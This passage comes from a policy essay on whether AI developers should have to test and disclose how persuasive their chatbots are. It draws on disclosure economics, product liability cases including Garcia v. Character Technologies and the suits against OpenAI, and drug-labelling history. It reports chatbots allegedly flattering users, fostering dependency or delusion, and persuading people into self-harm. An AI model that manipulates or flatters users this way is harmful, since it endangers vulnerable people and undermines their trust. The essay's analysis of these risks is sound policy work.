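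Developers could also keep learning about their models without producing anything that counted as a result, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has information, because it can demand documents and make people testify under oath. Finding out is easier if the firm ran a dated experiment with a score than if its staff only discussed the model on Slack.

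Legal liability could give developers another reason to test. If a firm has to pay for all the harm its product does, even when it was careful, Polinsky and Shavell find that a disclosure duty makes no difference to testing. Customers who expect full compensation don't care about the risk, and the firm wants to know about it because it will have to pay for the harm. If the firm pays only when it was careless, it can avoid liability by taking proper care, and a disclosure duty can again discourage testing. Full compensation is hard to imagine for persuasion, because a voter who changed sides after talking to a chatbot has no expense, such as a medical bill, to claim from the developer.

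### Requiring the test

The direct remedy is to make developers test as well as publish. Developers could then no longer avoid a bad score by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, but they doubt whether regulators know enough to do so.

American product rules require some safety tests but not others. Bicycle makers have to test whether the brakes work for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. A rule about persuasion could have similar gaps. If it required an experiment with short conversations about public policy, a developer could comply and learn nothing about whether its companion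 app can persuade a regular user to give away his savings.

The rule would also have to set the standard for the test. DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers who choose their own tests tend towards pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass. In the hospital example, a developer could replace its score with a certificate for any chatbot above 0.41. The certificate would bring in the same average price as publishing the exact scores, but the hospitals could not tell a chatbot at 0.42 from one at 0.99. A regulator could give the hospitals better information by raising the pass mark. Google's finding that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the company's critical level for manipulation is also a pass/fail result, although Google designed that level to detect severe risks, not to win customers.

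In theory, a duty to test might be enough without a duty to publish. If every developer has to test and customers know it, q is 1 and t is 0, so unravelling leads developers to publish voluntarily. In *Information Disclosure*, a set of university teaching notes, Georgiadis asks why mandatory disclosure laws are needed if sellers reveal everything voluntarily, then points out how much voluntary disclosure depends on every seller being perfectly informed. A duty to test would come close to meeting that condition. But customers would still have to treat silence as bad news, and Jin and colleagues found that many people don't, so requiring publication too would be safer.

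A basic experiment on persuasion is cheap, so cost is unlikely to be a serious objection for companies that train frontier models. The cost could still be a burden for a university group releasing a small model.

### When customers want a persuasive model

Hospitals want a chatbot that doesn't manipulate patients, but an advertiser or a political campaign may want the most persuasive chatbot it can buy. A developer that sells mainly to advertisers and campaigns would be glad to publish a high persuasion score and would have reason to hide a low one.

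Most large developers sell to both kinds of customer. Suppose that hospitals pay according to safety, x, and campaigns pay according to persuasiveness, which for simplicity is 1 − x. (In reality a chatbot can be persuasive and honest.) If campaigns account for a share a of the developer's potential sales, its average price after publishing is:

a(1 − x) + (1 − a)x = a + (1 − 2a)x

When campaigns make up 20% of the market, a chatbot with a safety score of 0.9 sells for 0.74 and one with a score of 0.1 sells for 0.26, so safe developers still want to publish. When campaigns make up 80%, the safer chatbot sells for 0.26 and the other for 0.74. When the market is evenly split, every chatbot sells for 0.5 regardless of its score, and no developer gains by publishing or testing. Even a 20% share for campaigns lowers the value of testing under voluntary disclosure to about 0.10, from 0.17 with no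 campaigns.

A missing score is therefore much harder to interpret. A developer that sells mainly to hospitals may withhold a score because its chatbot is manipulative, while one that sells mainly to advertisers may do so because its chatbot is unpersuasive. An outsider who doesn't know who the customers are can't tell which.

Grossman's result assumes that all consumers are alike, and he warned that it was hard to extend to markets with many types. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, studied competing firms whose products have several attributes and whose customers want different things. They found that firms may not disclose quality even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can make price competition fiercer. An AI company might likewise not want its model's persuasiveness to be easy to compare with a cheaper rival's.

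A developer can also show a campaign its persuasion results in a private sales meeting and leave them out of the system card. The campaign then pays extra for a persuasive chatbot, while the hospitals, which haven't seen the results, pay what they would pay any developer that doesn't publish. A duty to publish would stop this, because both groups would see them. This is a stronger economic argument for disclosure than any in the hospital example, where every customer wanted the same thing.

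Publishing persuasiveness scores would also change how developers test. A company that wants a high score can spend weeks on elicitation or raise the score through post-training. A league table meant to warn the public would help people with bad intentions, and it might also encourage some developers to make their models more persuasive. Fixed test conditions would address differences in elicitation effort, but not the extra training.

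The voters a campaign texts aren't the developer's customers. Unravelling could therefore lead every developer to tell campaigns privately how persuasive its chatbot is, without any voter finding out.

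## Does product liability law already require a warning?

American companies already have to warn people about some of the dangers of their products. This duty could cover a chatbot that persuades its users to harm themselves, although no court has yet reached a final decision on such a claim. The duty gives little protection to someone who loses money or changes a vote after talking to a chatbot, and it doesn't require developers to publish a score for how persuasive their models are.

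### What an injured person has to prove

Product liability is mostly state law, so the details vary. Many courts start from the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) makes a seller liable if a defective and unreasonably dangerous product causes physical harm, even if the seller took every possible care. Under Comment j, a note to that section, a product may be unreasonably dangerous because it lacks a warning. The seller has to warn of a danger the public doesn't generally recognise if the seller knows about it, or would with reasonable skill and foresight.

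Under section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a product is defective if a reasonable warning could have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and leaving out the warning makes the product "not reasonably safe".

In practice, an injured person usually has to prove six things:

1. The thing that caused the harm was a product.
2. It carried a foreseeable risk that users wouldn't recognise for themselves.
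3. The seller knew of the risk or should have known.
4. The seller gave no adequate warning.
5. An adequate warning would have prevented the harm.
6. The harm is of a kind that the law compensates.

Suppose the hypothetical company whose chatbot beat the canvassers puts the same model into a health app. The app convinces a man that his heart pills do more harm than good. He stops taking them and has a heart attack. The company knew from its experiment that the model was unusually persuasive but told nobody.

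### Are a chatbot's words a product?

The man's lawyers would first have to deal with *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). In that case, two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and they became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, but a federal appeals court in California ruled that product liability law covers a book as a physical object, not the ideas in it. The readers argued that the publisher should at least have printed a warning. The judges answered that a publisher couldn't know what to warn about without checking the text, which it had no duty to do.

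The same judges accepted other courts' rulings that aeronautical charts are products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, like a compass. They added that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot has something in common with both the chart and the mushroom book, since it is software whose output people read for advice.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (May 2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following ten months of using Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims to go ahead, including the claim for failure to warn. At that stage, the judge had to assume that everything Garcia alleged was true.

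Lawyers and journalists disagree about what she decided. *Judge* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's, reports that she held that a chatbot is a product and that its output isn't protected speech. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* also presents the ruling as broad, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes whether a chatbot is a product as still an open question. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* is closest to the order.

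Judge Conway wrote that Character.AI is a product "so far as" the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained both about what the characters said and about the app's design, including its lack of proper age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She said only that she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the output was speech, so the company can argue the point again later.

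A claim about persuasion doesn't fit neatly on either side of her line. The system's sentences persuaded the man to stop taking his pills, and under *Winter* a false sentence about pills is not a product, just as a false sentence about mushrooms is not. His lawyers would do better to challenge a choice that affected every conversation, such as training the model to win users' approval or leaving out a safeguard against medical advice. The company's experiment might help them, because an average over hundreds of conversations describes the system rather than any particular sentence. But a judge could still reply that a persuasive system harms people only through what it says.

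The developers reject the product label. OpenAI told a Florida court that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google has argued in a California case that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

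### Is the risk foreseeable, and is it obvious?

A high persuasion score doesn't by itself show that a product is dangerous. The invented company measured support for a driving charge, and the same persuasive ability could just as easily convince a patient to keep taking his pills. The legal test is whether there was a foreseeable risk of harm, so the man's case would be much stronger if the company had seen the model discourage people from taking medicine. That would be evidence of the model's propensity, or of its capability in a particular subject, and a single figure for opinion change doesn't measure either.

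Sellers also don't have to warn about dangers that everyone knows. Comment j gives the example of alcohol. In California, they don't have to warn trained professionals about dangers that people with that training should already know. In *Johnson v. American Standard, Inc.* (2008), an air-conditioning technician said the manufacturer should have warned him that maintenance work could produce a harmful gas. The California Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer for that reason.

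A developer could argue on this basis that everyone knows conversation can change minds, and that a campaign manager who buys a persuasive model knows what it is for. The argument about the campaign manager is a good one, but it doesn't apply to ordinary users. They may know that chatbots can be persuasive without noticing when one is influencing them, as the experiment with secretly biased AI advisers suggests. That makes the danger hard to call obvious.

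### What the seller should have known

A company can't avoid the duty to warn by not looking for dangers. The leading authority is *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), an asbestos case. Clarence Borel installed insulation for 33 years and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer, from the dust. Judge Wisdom held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their products, and more dangerous products required more research. According to ELR's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), a summary of the decision, the manufacturers had done no tests for harmful effects and had ignored research that had been public for more than 30 years.

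By the same reasoning, an AI developer should know the published research on persuasion, which now covers tens of thousands of conversations. It should probably also test a health app for harmful persuasion before selling it, since the possible injuries are serious and a basic experiment is cheap. This partly answers the worry that a disclosure law would make developers stop testing, because a developer that stops may still have to pay damages if a court decides it should have known about the danger.

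The liability can be large, because courts sometimes award punitive damages, which are extra damages intended to punish. *Is Your AI a "Guilty Party" in Civil and Criminal Cases?* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists situations in which courts have done so, including failing to warn of a known danger and failing to do adequate safety studies despite knowing of an increased risk.

But *Borel* doesn't create a separate duty to test, so nobody can sue a developer merely because it hasn't measured how persuasive its model is. A court considers the missing test only after someone has been hurt, and even then the developer can argue that the test would have found nothing. In California, it can also argue that the danger was unknowable at the time. The California Supreme Court allowed this defense in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), another asbestos case, by letting manufacturers present evidence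 about the state of scientific knowledge when they sold their products.

### Would a warning have made a difference?

Many chatbots already carry a notice that they can make mistakes. A court might well find this inadequate for the health app, because it covers the app's accuracy but not its power to persuade. A better warning, and one the man could have acted on, might read: "This assistant can be convincing when it is wrong. Do not stop taking a medicine without asking a doctor."

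A plaintiff would also have to show that he or she would have acted on a warning. Judge Conway explained that under Florida law a claim fails if the person never read the label or already knew about the danger. Character Technologies argued that Garcia should have described a habit of reading warnings or restricting her son's use of technology. The judge disagreed and accepted Garcia's statement that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known about its dangers.

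Other courts make this step easier. Comment j lets a seller who gives a warning assume that people will read and heed it. Many courts apply the same assumption to help injured people. If the seller gave no warning, they presume that the person would have heeded one unless the seller produces evidence to the contrary. California's courts have generally declined to adopt this "heeding presumption", which matters because many of the suits against OpenAI are in San Francisco.

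The presumption works well for a warning to wear gloves, because someone who puts on the gloves is protected. It works less well for persuasion, because a user can believe a warning, keep talking and still be persuaded. Research on AI literacy lessons and AI labels is mixed on whether being forewarned helps. The presumption is more convincing if heeding the warning means not using the product at all. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) quotes Charbel Habib, a father who is suing OpenAI, as saying that his 15-year-old son wouldn't have touched ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk.

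In *Doctrinal Collapse in Products Liability* (1990), the law professors James Henderson and Aaron Twerski argued that failure-to-warn claims in general are easy to allege and very hard to test. After an accident, a lawyer can nearly always think of a sentence that might have prevented it. Adding that sentence to a label seems harmless, although every extra warning makes people less likely to read the others, and a court can't easily measure that effect. The court also has little evidence of what the injured person would have done if warned. Henderson and Twerski, two of the doctrine's sharpest critics, later led the drafting of its current summary, the Restatement (Third).

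Their criticism has some force for chatbots, which could warn about invented facts, flattery, dependence, bad medical advice and persuasion all at once. But part of a claim about persuasion is easier to test than most. A developer could show a warning to half the people in an experiment and compare how much the chatbot persuaded each group. This would show whether the warning works on average, but not what the man with the heart pills would have done if warned.

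A developer may also learn about a danger after release. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) requires a warning after sale if a reasonable seller would give one. It lists four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and they probably don't know about the risk.
- The seller can get the warning to them, and they can act on it.
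- The risk is serious enough to justify the effort.

The conditions about reaching people often defeat claims over old machinery, because the manufacturer doesn't know who owns it. A chatbot company should be able to meet them easily, because it can show every user a message within a day. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic, it could have warned everyone who opened ChatGPT while it was restoring the older version. Whether the law required a warning would depend on how serious the risk of injury was, which OpenAI hadn't measured.

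### Whose harm counts?

Product liability can protect people who never bought or used the product. Judge Conway's order cites *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976), in which the Florida Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders whose injuries a manufacturer could foresee.

Several current cases test this idea on chatbots. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, is suing OpenAI. It alleges that ChatGPT had convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The family of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that OpenAI failed to warn the public about the dangers of ChatGPT, which the gunman had consulted. In response to a suit over the same shooting, OpenAI denied that it could have known the gunman's plans or that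 it owed anyone a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Warnings are poorly suited to protecting bystanders. A notice on the screen would have reached the killer, not the victim, and would have helped only if he had taken it seriously. A bystander's lawyers may do better to argue that the company should have designed the chatbot differently.

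Liability also depends on the kind of harm. Section 402A covers physical harm to people and their property. Courts usually leave purely financial losses to contract, fraud or consumer protection law, and they are cautious about claims for emotional distress without physical injury.

| What the chatbot persuades someone to do | Who suffers | Could the duty to warn apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop taking heart pills | The user, who has a heart attack | Possibly, if the court finds a defect in the app's design |
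| Attack someone | A person who may never have used the chatbot | Possibly, but a warning would have had to change the attacker's mind |
| Hand over savings | The user, who loses money | Usually not, though other laws may help |
| Change a vote | No one with an injury that a court could compensate | No |

Product liability doctrine is even less likely to cover harm to public debate. Suppose chatbots shift thousands of voters slightly towards one candidate. Each voter has lost nothing a court could put a price on, and most wouldn't know they had been influenced. These voters would also stay uninformed if a developer sold its persuasion results privately to a campaign, so product liability helps least where the economic argument for disclosure is strongest.

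### The cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. According to Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT was defective and that the company failed to warn users about psychological harm and addiction. In early 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with about a dozen similar cases, listed in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal reported 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December 2026 and described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as central.

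None of these cases has produced a ruling that settles the matter. Mondaq notes that the court in *Raine* had not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. The parties in *Garcia* announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms, so the court won't decide such questions there either. After the May 2025 order in that case, Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's might give false hope about how such lawsuits would end. But juries may be sympathetic to plaintiffs. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California returned verdicts against social media companies for harm to young users, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports.

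The families have to show what OpenAI knew or should have known. In *Raine*, part of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own logs of the conversations, which Verfassungsblog reports recorded 213 mentions of suicide. The family can use this to argue that the company had the information to see that the user was in danger. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege more generally that the danger of psychological dependency was known or knowable when OpenAI released GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). They also allege that an adequate warning would have made their son more sceptical and prompted him to get help from people. That is close to a claim that OpenAI should have warned him how persuasive the chatbot was, although the complaint is about dependency, not a persuasiveness test score.

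Character.AI's founders had built an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, at Google, and the plaintiff in *Garcia* alleged that Google knew of the dangers. She alleged that Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that its employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. She also cited internal reports about the model's dangers. Judge Conway held that these allegations, if true, could support the conclusion that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Because the case settled, no jury will decide whether they were true.

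In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of ignoring insiders' warnings, testing too little, and using sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users and keep them engaged. A claim about false statements depends less than a product liability claim on whether ChatGPT is a product. But if a developer has never said anything about persuasion, the states have fewer statements to challenge.

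### Lawsuits as a way to get documents

A lawsuit can force a company to reveal what it knows even if no law requires it to publish anything. Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. One purpose of coordinating the San Francisco cases was joint discovery, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026).

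Plaintiffs can use discovery to get records that a duty to publish test results wouldn't cover, such as the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discussed the GPT-4o update. Their lawyers can also require a witness to answer why the company didn't run a test.

Discovery is a slow and unreliable way to inform the public, though. It begins after someone has been hurt and covers only what is relevant to that person's claim. Courts often order the lawyers to keep company documents confidential, and a settlement can end the case before anyone presents them at trial. The public can search the tobacco industry's files largely because settlements in the 1990s required the companies to release them. The families suing OpenAI could ask for a similar term, but they may reasonably put prompt compensation ahead of creating a public archive.

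### The EU's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, though a substantial update to an older chatbot can bring it under the new rules. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

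The directive doesn't create a separate claim for failure to warn. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, a court considers the product's instructions and warnings, how people can be expected to use it, and whether it can learn after its release. A warning isn't a complete defence, because it can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

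Injured Europeans also get help with evidence, which matters because most European courts have nothing as broad as American discovery. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court presumes the same if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its role in the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

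The man with the heart pills could use these rules to get the results of the invented company's experiment. If the company refused to hand them over, he would no longer have to prove a defect. But the court would limit disclosure to what his case required and protect trade secrets, so other users might never see the results.

EU product liability law may still not cover harm caused by words. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided *KRONE-Verlag*, a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that bad advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes information from its definition of a product. Verfassungsblog describes the consequence for chatbots as uncertain, since a court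 could treat their answers either as information or as the main function of the software.

People who use a health app for its answers probably consider those answers part of the product, but judges may be reluctant to treat a sentence in an app differently from the same sentence in a newspaper.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. It could help someone who became seriously ill after a chatbot strengthened his delusions claim compensation for psychological harm. Someone who gave his savings to a fraudster, or a voter whom a chatbot misled, would have to rely on other laws.

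### A warning or a score?

The duty to warn supports requiring warnings about injuries that a developer can foresee. Gordon-Tapiero argues in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* that companies whose AI companions are known to harm vulnerable users should at least warn them. If a developer learns that long conversations worsen some users' delusions, the case for telling users is strong under both Restatements, provided the court treats the chatbot as a product.

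It is much harder to argue that the duty to warn requires publishing a capability score. A warning has to help someone avoid an injury, and the man with the heart pills wouldn't know what to do after reading "this model shifts opinions by 5 points." Henderson and Twerski would probably add that the score distracts from the sentence about asking a doctor. A developer could therefore fully meet its duty to warn without publishing the score.

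The persuasiveness score could be more useful to a deployer, such as a company that bought the model for its health app. Product liability law already recognises warnings given through an intermediary, as when drug makers warn doctors, and it can hold the supplier of a defective component liable. But a developer might satisfy a court with a plain instruction not to use the model for medical advice, without disclosing the score.

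## What does drug labelling show about compelled disclosure?

American drug companies have to disclose far more about their products than AI developers do. They have the information because the law makes them run trials before they can sell a drug. Drug regulation is therefore a better model for a law that requires both testing and disclosure than for one that requires only disclosure. But many drug results are missing, and two prominent warnings may have scared patients away from useful treatment.

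### From trial to label

A drug's label, in the legal sense, is a document of many pages written mainly for doctors. A company produces and maintains it in six steps:

1. The company tests the drug on people. It usually discusses the main trials beforehand with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the endpoint, which is the outcome that will decide whether the drug worked.
2. It applies for approval and sends the FDA the results of all its trials, including the failures. FDA staff review the data and can refuse approval.
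3. The company and the FDA settle the label's wording. A regulation, 21 CFR 201.57, fixes the contents, and the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lists the headings in their compulsory order. They include uses, dosage, adverse reactions and drug interactions.
4. If the drug can cause death or serious injury, the FDA may require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. It normally bases the warning on evidence from patients.
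5. Once the drug is on sale, the company reports side effects to the FDA. Under the federal *Labeling Requirements for Prescription Drugs and/or Insulin*, it must update the label when new information makes it inaccurate, false or misleading.
6. Under the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, the company also registers most of its trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and posts the results there, generally within a year of finishing.

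The agreed endpoint makes the later steps much more useful. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* describes 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 drugs, all of which measured the change in a depression severity score. Researchers could therefore pool the trials and compare the drugs. Nobody could do that with AI developers' published persuasion results, because each company measured something different.

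Under similar rules, the hypothetical company that tested its chatbot against canvassers would have had to agree its topics, prompts and control group with a regulator before recruiting anyone, and couldn't have changed the control group afterwards to get a lower score. Under the labelling rules, companies must also use human data whenever possible and identify any conclusion based on animals. OpenAI based its last persuasion rating on two games between chatbots, which is comparable to basing a drug label on tests in mice.

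### The trials that doctors didn't see

For decades, drug companies have had to give the FDA their trial results, but for much of that time they could choose which ones to publish. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in America as Paxil. Fox News reported that he accused GSK of running at least five studies of the drug in children and adolescents but releasing only one. Albert (2004) reported that doctors had written roughly 2.1 million paroxetine prescriptions for American children.

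The evidence included a leaked company memo about a trial in which paroxetine had not helped adolescents. The memo recommended managing the release of the data "to minimize any potential negative commercial impact". GSK called the charges "unfounded" and settled within three months. It paid $2.5 million, equal to about four and a half hours of the drug's worldwide sales, and agreed to put its trial results in a public register.

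The law firm Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) points out that GSK had already given all its paediatric results to the FDA and presented some of the unfavourable ones at medical conventions. So the FDA had results that, according to the lawsuit, GSK had kept from doctors, and it used them. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) describes how the FDA found that suicidal behaviour had been classified inconsistently across trials, and asked experts at Columbia University to reclassify the reports without knowing who had taken the drug. Across 23 trials, published and unpublished, young people on antidepressants had 71% higher odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour than those on a placebo.

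Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, measured how much the journals had left out. They compared the FDA's files on the 74 trials, which had 12,564 patients, with what the companies had published. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review, gives their figures:

| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished | Total |
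|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 48 out of 51, or 94%, had succeeded. The FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the FDA's data did. Doctors couldn't correct for this by discounting every drug equally, because the companies had published all the fluoxetine (Prozac) trials but only a third of the bupropion trials.

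Congress passed the 2007 act a few months before Turner's paper appeared, so the paper confirmed the problem but didn't prompt the law. Registration helps because it shows outsiders that a trial exists. In the example of the hospitals buying chatbots, a developer with a bad score could pass for one that had never tested. A drug company can't do that once it has registered a trial, and it can't skip testing because it needs trials to get approval. An AI law that required developers to register tests but not to run them would let them avoid disclosure by not testing.

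When companies give results only to a regulator, the public can also end up with incomplete information. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers used a freedom of information request to get the FDA's files on six antidepressants. The FDA left out the average improvement in nine trials that had failed to show a benefit. The researchers found the missing figures for four of those trials in GSK's public register.

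### Do sponsors obey the reporting rules?

In April 2026 the FDA said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting rules had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results from more than 3,000 trials. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh wrote as head of the FDA's drug centre that reporting had improved after detailed rules took effect in 2017. Large companies generally did better than academic medical centres, probably because they have departments for this kind of work.

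Weak enforcement is the most likely reason for the gap. The maximum fine is $15,107 a day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, or about $5.5 million a year. But RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, found no fines recorded on the FDA's website for the previous five years. The agency does send formal notices. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the most recent went to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October. A sponsor that receives one has 30 days to correct the problem before it risks a fine.

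Europe has had similar trouble. Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a study in which fewer than half of the drug trials required to post results did so fully and on time. Some sponsors uploaded a summary that left out participant numbers or the result for the main endpoint. An AI developer could similarly publish a persuasion score without the details needed to interpret it, unless the law listed them.

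Drug companies have a much stronger reason to send their trials to the FDA than to post results on a website on time. They can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, but they risk little by posting late. No American agency has to approve a chatbot before release, so a disclosure law for AI would start with the weaker incentive. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and a regulator could check their system cards more easily than thousands of trials.

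### Who keeps a label up to date?

In 2000, Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine. The staff injected Phenergan, a nausea drug made by Wyeth, by a method that risked sending the drug into an artery. The drug entered an artery, and she developed gangrene and lost her forearm. The label mentioned the danger but didn't tell doctors to avoid that method. Wyeth argued that she couldn't sue over a label the FDA had approved.

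In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a drug manufacturer is responsible for the content of its label at all times, even after the FDA has approved it. FDA rules allow a company to strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, so Wyeth could have strengthened its own. The Court noted that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the agency does, especially as new risks emerge.

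This reasoning applies even more strongly to AI, because a developer knows about an update before any regulator could, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Responsibility is harder to assign after a deployer has retrained a model to be more persuasive, because the developer might not know about the change.

### Did the antidepressant warning do harm?

In October 2004, after the Columbia review, the FDA required a boxed warning on all antidepressants about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. It later extended the warning to young adults. The agency wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, but many doctors seem to have stopped prescribing the drugs instead.

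Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, examined the records of 11 American health plans. They projected the trends from before the first FDA advisories in 2003, then compared the projection with what happened in the second year after the boxed warning:

| Age | Antidepressant use | Poisonings by psychotropic drugs | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
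| 10 to 17 | −31.0% | +21.7% | No change |
| 18 to 29 | −24.3% | +33.7% | No change |
| 30 to 64 | −14.5% | +5.2%, not statistically significant | No change |

The fall among people over 30 is striking because the warning was not about them. Poisonings by psychotropic drugs, mostly tranquillisers, served as a proxy for suicide attempts, which insurance records often miss. The increases, though they sound large, amounted to about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people.

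Critics attacked the study within months. Moore (2014), in *Antidepressants increase, rather than decrease, risk of suicidal behaviours in younger patients*, wrote that it had "four substantial flaws", any one of which would invalidate it. Much of the dispute was about using poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues cited research in which about 80% of such poisonings were suicide attempts, although these poisonings accounted for only 38% of all attempts. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia, told Psychiatric News (2014) that most such poisonings are not suicide attempts. Spielmans and colleagues add that two of the researchers behind the 80% figure objected to this use of it. They also find it illogical that fewer prescriptions for psychiatric drugs would lead to more poisonings with them.

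A decade later, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (2024) and agreed with Lu. They found 34 studies, of which 11 met their standards for research design. Several of the 11 found large reductions in mental health care, followed by more poisonings and more suicide deaths. Only one had measured whether doctors monitored young patients more closely, and it found no sign that they did. Soumerai recommended moving the boxed warning into the list of routine warnings or removing it altogether, according to Patient Care Online (2024). But Soumerai, Lu and a third member of the review team had also worked on the 2014 study, so the review isn't an independent check on it.

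The evidence that treatment fell is much stronger than the evidence that the fall caused suicide attempts. Many other things affect suicide rates, and Lu's study found no change in deaths. The drop in treatment also may not last. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found only temporary dips in Britain and the Netherlands, while use of the main class of antidepressants doubled between 2000 and 2010. It also found the dips coincided with heavy media coverage, so the coverage may have frightened people more than the label did.

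The randomised trials did show a higher risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and patients had good reason to want to know about it. If the FDA made a mistake, it was to assume that doctors would respond to a frightening warning by monitoring patients more closely. A regulator could avoid that mistake with a chatbot warning by testing it in an experiment before making it compulsory.

### The hormone therapy warning

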